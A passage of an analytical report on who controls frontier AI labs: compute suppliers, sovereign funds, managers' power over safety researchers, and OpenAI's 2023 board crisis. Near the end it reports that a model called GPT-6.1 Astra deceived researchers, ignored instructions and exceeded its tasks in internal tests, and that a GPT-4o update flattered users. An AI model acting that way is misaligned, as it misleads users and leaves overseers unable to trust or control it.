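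More recent evidence favours Anthropic. *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal* (Shaw, 2026), a short and thinly sourced article, reports that SpaceX cut its asking prices and Anthropic handed back some older chips in the first week of December. It also reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had begun to see prices for Nvidia's chips cool more broadly. If prices keep cooling into 2027, a termination notice will be a greater threat to SpaceX than to Anthropic. Anthropic also has a reason to leave, since it says that compute on short contracts costs significantly more than comparable compute on long ones.

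### What suppliers stand to lose

Compute suppliers also depend on the labs that rent from them. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Some smaller companies depend on the labs almost entirely. Nscale, a data-centre company, holds a commitment worth 3,133 times its annual revenue, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). When the *Financial Times* reported on 8 October that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearer $50 billion than $70 billion, CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% and Oracle's by 6%.

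Suppliers that borrow against a lab's promise to pay can hardly threaten to cut it off. The danger for the lab is that they may fail to build what they promised. To reassure people, Oracle said in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded after it raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could each survive the loss of any one lab. But Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic were each worth roughly $200 billion at its offering, while the minimum under Amazon's contract averages about $11 billion a year. If either company tried to get slightly more money out of Anthropic and alarmed Anthropic's other shareholders, its stake could lose far more value than it gained. The stakes give both companies a reason for restraint, even though they carry no vote. That reason would be weaker if the companies'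 own models were competing with Anthropic's for a market worth more than the stake.

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the equipment. The leases cost $125.2 billion over five years before interest. Nobody else will have a claim on those chips, so no supplier will have to choose between providing them to Anthropic and using them for its own models. But Anthropic will still not own the sites. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, far less than its leases cost. Broadcom and two of Anthropic's competitors, Google and Amazon, may also provide up to $77 billion of financing between them.

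Having several suppliers protects a lab best when they do not all run short at once. If Google raised its price while Amazon had spare capacity, Anthropic could move some of its work to Amazon. In a general shortage, each supplier would have other customers waiting, and Anthropic would have to rely on its contracts.

### Whether suppliers have used their power

The CMA found that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI rested partly on its supply of computing. But published accounts of these contracts do not describe a supplier withholding capacity, or threatening to, in order to change which model a lab trained or when the lab released it. A private threat might never become public, since neither side would gain much by revealing it. A lab that expected a threat might also have changed its plans before the supplier made one.

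A supplier can also affect a lab without withholding compute. Fable 5 was suspended after a report by Amazon's researchers, but Anthropic kept its compute throughout.

Musk has made the strongest claim to power over a lab's conduct. When SpaceX began renting compute to Anthropic, he wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take it back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the contract contains this right, and Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. From January 2027, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice to end the rental without a reason, so Musk may not need such a clause if he is willing to lose the rent.

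## Sovereign wealth funds as investors and hosts

A sovereign wealth fund invests a government's money, which usually comes from oil revenue, foreign reserves or budget surpluses. Few other investors can put billions of dollars into a single private company, so labs that needed more money every year turned to these funds. Their stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the former xAI are mostly small and carry few votes. The funds could still influence a lab if the lab expects to need their money again, or if their governments host its computers.

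### What the funds own

MGX, an AI investor based in Abu Dhabi, holds stakes in all three labs, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. Its founding partners are Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign funds, and G42, an AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs MGX. Singapore's two state investors are GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, and Temasek. The Saudi money comes mainly through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

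| Investor | Lab | Date | Size of the round | Investor's own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | Not public |
| GIC | Anthropic | September 2025, February and May 2026 | $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion | Not public |
| MGX | Anthropic | February and May 2026 | $30 billion and $65 billion | Not public |
| Temasek | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Not public |
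| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | Not public |
| UAE group including MGX | OpenAI | November 2026 | Up to $20 billion | Reportedly several billion dollars |
| MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | Not public |
| Humain | xAI | February 2026 | Same round | $3 billion |

GIC has been the most prominent of these investors. GIC (2026) announced in February that it had led Anthropic's $30 billion round with the investment firm Coatue. It then co-led Anthropic's May round, for which Anthropic (2026) named 28 financial investors, including MGX and Temasek. MGX was also one of five firms that led a roughly $10 billion part of OpenAI's March round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026).

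None of these funds has announced a board seat, a board observer or a veto at any of the three labs. They may have undisclosed rights, since Google's side letter with Anthropic stayed secret until a regulator found it. But their shares can carry only a small fraction of the votes. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $10 billion of Anthropic's Class A stock would be about 0.7% of the company and 0.5% of the general vote. When SpaceX bought xAI, Humain's xAI shares became about 0.25% of SpaceX, where Musk has 86% of the votes.

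### The case for taking the funds at their word

Financial returns alone could explain why a fund buys such shares. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. After allowing for the new shares it sold in between, an investor in the September round made roughly six times its money in 14 months. GIC intends to keep its shares now that Anthropic is listed, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). One would expect this of a fund that mainly seeks returns.

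US law gives foreign governments another reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business, and the president can block it. A 2018 law extended these reviews to some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology or sensitive personal data. The committee can review such a stake if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology beyond voting its shares. A fund can usually avoid review by buying a smaller stake without any of these rights.

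The committee does act against small investments. In 2023 it reportedly made Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Altman had also backed. Prosperity7 had led a funding round of only $25 million. Gulf investors may find reviews easier now, because in February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster process for investors from friendly countries that keep their distance from China.

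However, the law weakens one argument for the passive view, because a fund may avoid board seats just to avoid a review, not because it is uninterested in influence. The committee also considers the rights an investor receives, not whether the company hopes to get more money from it next year.

### Needing the same investor again

SoftBank's contract gave it the power to halve an investment in OpenAI. A sovereign wealth fund that has joined several funding rounds doesn't need such a clause, because it can decline to join the next one. Executives who know this may avoid decisions that would annoy the fund, even before it complains.

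OpenAI has more reason to worry about this than Anthropic does. It has promised to pay its compute suppliers far more than it earns, and until it lists its shares, it depends on private investors for new equity. In October it was discussing raising as much as $10 billion from MGX and other UAE funds, a third of the round it had planned.

Altman then went to Abu Dhabi, where on 2 November he met the crown prince and OpenAI signed four agreements (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The emirate's government will use OpenAI's models to check permit applications against its rules, beginning with food imports. Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. A G42 subsidiary signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to businesses, schools and government offices across the UAE. Four days later, OpenAI received $11 billion from unnamed investors,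 according to Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported the same day that a UAE group including MGX was expected to be the largest investor in the round, with several billion dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were discussing hundreds of millions each.

The timing shows how closely the UAE's roles as investor and customer are linked, but it does not show that OpenAI conceded anything. OpenAI sells its models to governments and companies in many countries and would presumably have wanted these contracts anyway. If Abu Dhabi did use its money to get something, better terms on software would be much less worrying than a say in what OpenAI builds or releases, and there is no public evidence that it has such a say.

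Investors got OpenAI to lower its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, although Stanciuc notes that OpenAI had presented the higher figure as fixed. Selling $20 billion of stock at the lower valuation costs existing shareholders about 0.2% more of the company, or a little over $2 billion, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. As long as other investors will buy at some price, a lab can replace a fund that makes unwelcome demands by offering the others a discount. The fund has real leverage only when a discount would not attract enough money to replace its own. OpenAI may have been closer to that point than it wanted, since it also had to shrink the round.

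Anthropic is much further from it. It had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and had spent very little of it, as Mowshowitz points out. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Its public offering was the largest on record at the time, according to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Zinner lists no sovereign fund among the buyers in the accompanying private sale. Sovereign funds may have bought shares in the public offering, but Anthropic can now sell stock to thousands of investors without asking any government's fund to join.

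### Anthropic's change of position

In early 2024, the administrators of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, were selling its stake of nearly 8% in Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Anthropic did not object to Gulf money in general, and a company affiliated with Mubadala bought about $500 million of the non-voting shares. Ruling out Saudi buyers cost Anthropic no money, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors.

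In July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably "enrich dictators" and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

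Amodei distinguished between taking Gulf money and building large data centres in the Gulf, which he still considered dangerous. Anthropic had wanted the US government to stop such projects, because otherwise each lab would feel pressure to go further than its rivals. He proposed accepting investments only if they were purely financial. He admitted that investors who implicitly promised to join future rounds could gain some soft power, making their later requests harder to resist. He wrote that Anthropic should find out how much it could raise without agreeing to such requests, and refuse them if they came.

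The Qatar Investment Authority invested less than two months later. Anthropic listed it among the significant investors in the September round, though bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) reported that the size of its stake was undisclosed. MGX co-led the February 2026 round and invested again in May. Anthropic named no Saudi fund in its announcements of these rounds, so it seems to have kept that part of its earlier position.

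The memo is the best evidence that large funders can shape a lab's decisions without exercising any rights. Amodei is a researcher and a founder, and he changed his policy before the Qatari fund had invested. He was also explaining an unpopular choice to his staff, so he had little reason to exaggerate how uncomfortable it was. But he does not describe a demand from Qatar or the UAE. Competition from other labs made the money necessary, and any sufficiently rich investor that Anthropic disliked would have posed the same problem. In Herman's terms, the need for capital constrained Anthropic, but no fund controlled it.

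The memo may also have overestimated how much Anthropic needed Gulf money. American investment firms and GIC led the next three rounds, which raised $108 billion in all. We can't tell how much of that would have come without the Gulf funds, because they did not disclose how much they invested and their presence may have reassured other investors.

Accepting the money does not seem to have silenced Amodei. In January 2026 he wrote that undemocratic governments with large data centres could in principle seize them and use the AI systems inside, although this worried him less than China did. A lab afraid of its investors would probably have left that sentence out. But an essay does an investor little harm, and a harder test would be whether Anthropic lobbied against a particular project that MGX wanted.

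### Stargate UAE

OpenAI accepted the kind of project that Amodei had hoped Washington would prevent. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026.

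This arrangement separates ownership of the site from the ability to use it. G42 and its backers have the residual control rights over the buildings, and Emirati courts and police have authority over what happens inside them. The government could order the site to close, take it over or cut its electricity. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that at full capacity the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now. In a shortage, the state would have to choose between the data centre and other users.

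However, the UAE cannot fill the buildings without American export licences for advanced AI chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each uses about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would use 70 megawatts, about a third of the first phase's capacity and 7% of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt, which would need around 500,000 chips. The United States approved much larger purchases in July 2026, after the UAE helped it in a military campaign in the Middle East, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

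The United States also has leverage over the host. If the UAE seized the site, it would keep the chips it had already received but could expect no more, and it would lose OpenAI's newest models. Washington could also cut off the models directly, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. A similar order to OpenAI would force Abu Dhabi's permit offices to find another supplier. OpenAI has little control over any of this, because the two governments decide on the licences, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

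The UAE's power over OpenAI as a host also depends on how much of OpenAI's computing is there. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE equal 2% of the 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems that OpenAI planned in 2025, and the whole project equals 10%. Losing the first phase would be a minor disruption, but losing a tenth of its capacity during a shortage could force OpenAI to delay a training run or turn customers away. OpenAI would then find it hardest to refuse a request from Abu Dhabi.

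Iran is currently a greater danger to the project than the Emirati government is. The UAE was revising its plans for the whole campus in September 2026 because of the Iran war, according to six people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Iran had named the data centre as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a new plan to replace the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites around the country. Spreading out the hardware protects it from missiles, but all of it would remain under the Emirati government's jurisdiction.

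OpenAI could rent replacement computers, but it could not undo the theft of a model's weights. People with physical access to the servers have a better chance of copying the weights than outsiders do, which is one reason to encrypt them and to have American companies operate the site. If someone did steal a copy, neither OpenAI's board nor the researchers who trained the model could decide how it was used.

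## How owners' authority reaches researchers' daily work

Researchers take instructions from their managers, and hardly ever from investors, directors or compute suppliers. Managers can also dismiss a researcher, move her to another team, cut her share of the processors, stop her from publishing, and release a model that she thinks is unsafe. They have these powers because the board appointed the executives above them, but they don't have to consult the board each time they use them. When a researcher is overruled, it is therefore usually by a manager, and more evidence is needed to show that the owners were behind the decision.

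### Jobs and teams

Employers in California can normally dismiss people at any time without giving a reason. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the company had also held against him a memo he sent to directors about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI has since dismissed three more safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Labs have good reason to punish leaks because their methods are valuable. But they can also use a rule against leaking to get rid of a critic, and outsiders can rarely tell which has happened.

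Managers can also change a researcher's work without dismissing her. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the *Financial Times* found in July 2026 that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year. Some of them may have wanted to move, but the team's Nobel-winning work evidently did not entitle it to stay together.

### The compute promised to Superalignment

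In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. OpenAI publicly promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the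 decisions.

The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year until a large final instalment. Under the last schedule, a small first-year budget would not have broken the promise, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before it could receive the final instalment. OpenAI could have given the remaining compute to safety work elsewhere in the company, but outsiders have no figures to check whether it did.

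The pledge would also have taken a shrinking share of OpenAI's compute, because it covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. If capacity tripled every year, that amount would be only about 2% of the total two years later. The managers refused the team's requests in the first year, when keeping the promise would have taken the largest share.

Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then told the rest of the team, which had about 25 people, that it was reassigning them.

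OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones. That strategy is defensible, but it does not explain why the team had not received its compute.

Leike complained about the compute shortfall under his own name, and Kahn's anonymous sources agreed that it existed. Some of these sources may have been former members who wanted more processors for their own team, as every team in a lab probably does. They disagreed about the shortfall's history. Five said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Altman was dismissed, with Sutskever voting against him, and then returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

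According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever remained an employee for six months after those events but had no access to the team's work. In Rajan and Zingales's theory, such access gives experts power. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Labs similarly control access to model weights. They have to limit it to prevent theft, but researchers who want to study what happens inside a model can do very little without the weights.

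There is no public sign that Microsoft or any other investor asked OpenAI to refuse the requests. The executives who refused them were technical people themselves, so the case looks more like Burnham's coordinators overruling specialists than owners overruling experts. The investors' influence was probably indirect, because OpenAI needed successful products to raise more money, and processors used on a problem of the distant future cannot also serve customers or train the next product.

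### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

According to Fortune (2024), around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman, who went to Anthropic. Later that year OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied how well the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she had seen none in which she could do the work she wanted. She left, and told the court it would be difficult to achieve the company's mission without that work (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). On cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether she understood how much compute AI development needs, such as the capacity that came through deals with Microsoft. The question raised a difficulty for her side, since a frontier safety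 team also depends on those deals.

A third team, Preparedness, tested models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The newsletter Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who took over the team in July 2024, later stepped down and announced that he had become an intern at OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

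In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness altogether. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the two accounts agree about who does the work. They differ over whether several specialists with one boss still make up a team. That could matter if, say, a model is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself, and each specialist finds the risk in their own area acceptable, but no one studies the two abilities together.

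Safety staff who report to a research executive can learn about a new model earlier, and may find it easier to get compute because the executive controls a large budget. But the same executive wants the next model finished and supervises the people whose tests could delay it. OpenAI's two overlapping boards have much the same problem.

### Permission to publish

Publishing lets a researcher build a reputation outside the company and lets other scientists check her work. A lab's managers can stop her from publishing because her results normally belong to her employer.

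Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in 2025, according to seven current and former scientists who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, researchers now had to convince several people that a paper was worth publishing, and the lab could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab had also held back work that showed Google's models performing less well or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report, so they do not confirm one another.

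DeepMind replied that the changes prevent wasted effort by helping researchers find out early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both points may be true, but we can learn little from the number of papers about which ones are missing. One researcher doubted that the lab would now release anything like Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind most language models. Google has an obvious motive to withhold similar work, because OpenAI used that design to build ChatGPT.

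The dispute at OpenAI concerned economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), citing WIRED, he told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other insiders said the company had become more cautious about publishing on job losses and preferred positive findings. Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, had also complained when he left in 2024 that it was hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

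Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects. But because it also puts AI into the world, he wrote, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". Kwon came close to accepting that OpenAI's economists cannot work as they would at a university. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist. But a larger team can still have trouble publishing unwelcome results, so the expansion does not answer the complaint.

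These cases only partly support the prediction that experts lose their freedom when investors are dissatisfied. DeepMind fits the prediction, since it tightened its rules after ChatGPT had embarrassed Google. But OpenAI's investors had just agreed to put in $40 billion when Cunningham left, so competition and public attention explain the limits on its researchers better than investor dissatisfaction does.

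### Stock and silence

Labs pay researchers partly in stock that vests, meaning they earn the right to keep it over time, often four years. If a researcher receives $4 million of stock that vests in equal monthly parts over four years and resigns after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and forfeits $2.5 million. The unvested stock gives her a reason to stay and to get on with her managers. She would normally expect to keep the vested stock whatever she does next.

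A researcher's contract also limits what she can say. A confidentiality clause stops her from revealing the company's secrets, and a non-disparagement clause stops her from criticising the company, even if she relies only on public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements combined these terms and were unusually harsh. Departing employees had to promise not to disparage the company, and OpenAI could take back their vested stock if they broke the promise or acknowledged that it existed. OpenAI told staff that anyone who refused to sign would lose the stock too. The researcher in the example would have to choose between $1.5 million and the freedom to explain why she left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024 because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign. He later said that the stock he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

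The threat also affected what the public could learn. Some of Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team's compute stayed anonymous because they feared for their stock, and others for their jobs.

After the news site Vox published the terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock and would correct its paperwork. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested stock. This makes his explanation harder to accept, though chief executives do sign documents they have not read closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested stock and released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had made the same promise in return.

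OpenAI's record of never enforcing the clause offers limited reassurance, because the company never has to enforce it if nearly everyone signs and stays silent. OpenAI's quick retreat also shows that the clause was easier to defend while few people knew about it.

### What whistleblower laws protect

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators. Even without those agreements, ordinary whistleblower law would not have covered many such reports, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and few laws then set safety requirements for AI models.

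California filled part of this gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier lab may not punish them for disclosing a danger or use a contract to stop them. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

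| Disclosure | Does the California act protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Yes, if she has reasonable cause |
| The same tester tells a newspaper | No |
| A safety researcher tells her manager that the lab is breaking its published safety framework | Yes, because the act requires large labs to follow it |
| A safety researcher complains online that her team lacks compute | No |
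| An economist reports that the lab is holding back a study of job losses | No |

Leike's posts and Cunningham's message would therefore probably fall outside the act. Large labs must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously, and must normally pass these reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. That could help a board that otherwise hears only what executives choose to tell it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the act can give people with formal authority better information, but it gives the employee who reports a danger no say in how those people respond.

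The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It protects more people, including contractors, and sometimes protects those who go to the press. But most researchers at the leading labs work in California or London, where they generally cannot rely on it.

### Who decides what a test means

A manager can approve half the processors a team requests with little idea of which experiment the team should run. The Superalignment researchers chose their own experiments within a small budget, and in December 2023 they published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Researchers also decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake in the code, and executives usually have to rely on their judgment.

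Researchers' judgment matters most in evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Suppose a lab must add safeguards if a model can complete 20 of 40 hacking tasks. With simple instructions, the model completes 12. The testers then spend two weeks giving it better tools and more attempts, and it completes 22. Executives who saw only the first result would release the model, but the second result requires them to add safeguards first. The testers chose the tasks and tools and decided when to stop looking for a higher score.

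But executives decide how much time the testers get, so they can influence a safety finding by setting a launch date. Fortune reported that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o in spring 2024. In the example, a nine-day limit would probably have left the testers with a number below 20, without anybody overruling them.

The testers may also be the less cautious side, as OpenAI's staff were before the Hugging Face break-in.

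### Releases that changed and releases that went ahead

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but numerical tests and trials with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI released the update. It withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had been wrong to ignore the testers. This is one of the clearest recent examples of a lab overruling its own experts, partly because OpenAI described it in public. It also shows a limit of real authority, because the testers had only an impression to set against numerical results that favoured release.

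Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 before publishing the model's safety report. It told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that the report was coming. There is no evidence that safety staff opposed the launch. But outside scientists and governments could not check the tests while the public was already using the model.

The best evidence on the other side comes from early August 2026, when OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra because it was significantly better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI also delayed Astra's wider release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework, which requires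 safeguards even during development. The test results clearly affected the schedule, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the delay probably lasted weeks rather than months.

OpenAI then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) summarizes reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and went beyond its assigned tasks. Cancelling a model costs more than briefly delaying it, especially when a company is looking for new investors, as OpenAI was that month. The cancellation is strong evidence that researchers' findings can stop a product.

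The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that researchers can prevail over their owners. Customers do not want an assistant that lies to them and opens their apps without permission, so an executive who cared only about revenue might have cancelled it too. OpenAI also had the new GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. A harder test would be whether a company cancelled a model that customers loved but safety staff considered dangerous, with no substitute ready.

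Even staff whose findings sometimes stop a release may have little influence over how fast the company works. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches but did not decide how quickly one followed another, resigned days after the cancellation became public. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his complaint that the rush between launches left too little room for care. According to Bot Mutiny, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures that get larger as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

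## Researchers' power to leave, and the reversal at OpenAI in November 2023

A board that dismisses a chief executive cannot make anyone work for his replacement. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors exercised their right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they took him back five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to resign. The reversal is the best-documented case at a frontier lab of exit, which means influencing an organisation by leaving it or credibly threatening to leave. The case is hard to interpret because the company's largest investor wanted much the same thing as the staff.

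### Why leaving can work

A lab owns its code and model weights, but much of what its researchers know exists only in their heads. They remember which experiments failed, what made the last large training run unstable and whom to ask when it happens again. Galbraith's argument therefore suggests that a lab can lose far more when a whole team leaves than when one researcher does.

California law makes it easy for researchers to leave for a competitor. Many employers elsewhere use non-compete clauses, which bar a former employee from joining a rival for some time. California has had a law against such restraints since 1872, and since 2024 it has also refused to enforce clauses signed in other states. An engineer can therefore resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the older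 technology cluster around Boston, because employees carried ideas from one company to another. Trade secret law still forbids the engineer to take files or hand over a confidential method, but she will remember which methods don't work.

Google DeepMind's researchers in London have less freedom to move to a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the lab used non-competes of up to a year for some UK staff and paid them during that period. The field changes every few months, so a researcher who sits out a year loses much of her value to a rival.

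In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation with complaining from inside it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who could easily leave. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, and then nobody is left to complain about it. A researcher may therefore have more influence while threatening to resign than after resigning.

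### The five days

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman and Greg Brockman ran the company, Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outside directors. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). At the other directors' request, Sutskever then wrote a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AI safely. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, relying partly on that report (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest.

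The directors announced the decision at noon on Friday 17 November and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board. Within hours he resigned from the company, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra).

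The dismissal also threatened to cost the staff a lot of money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to go ahead, or thought the price would fall, according to The Information. That night the sale looked safer, because staff were working to bring Altman back.

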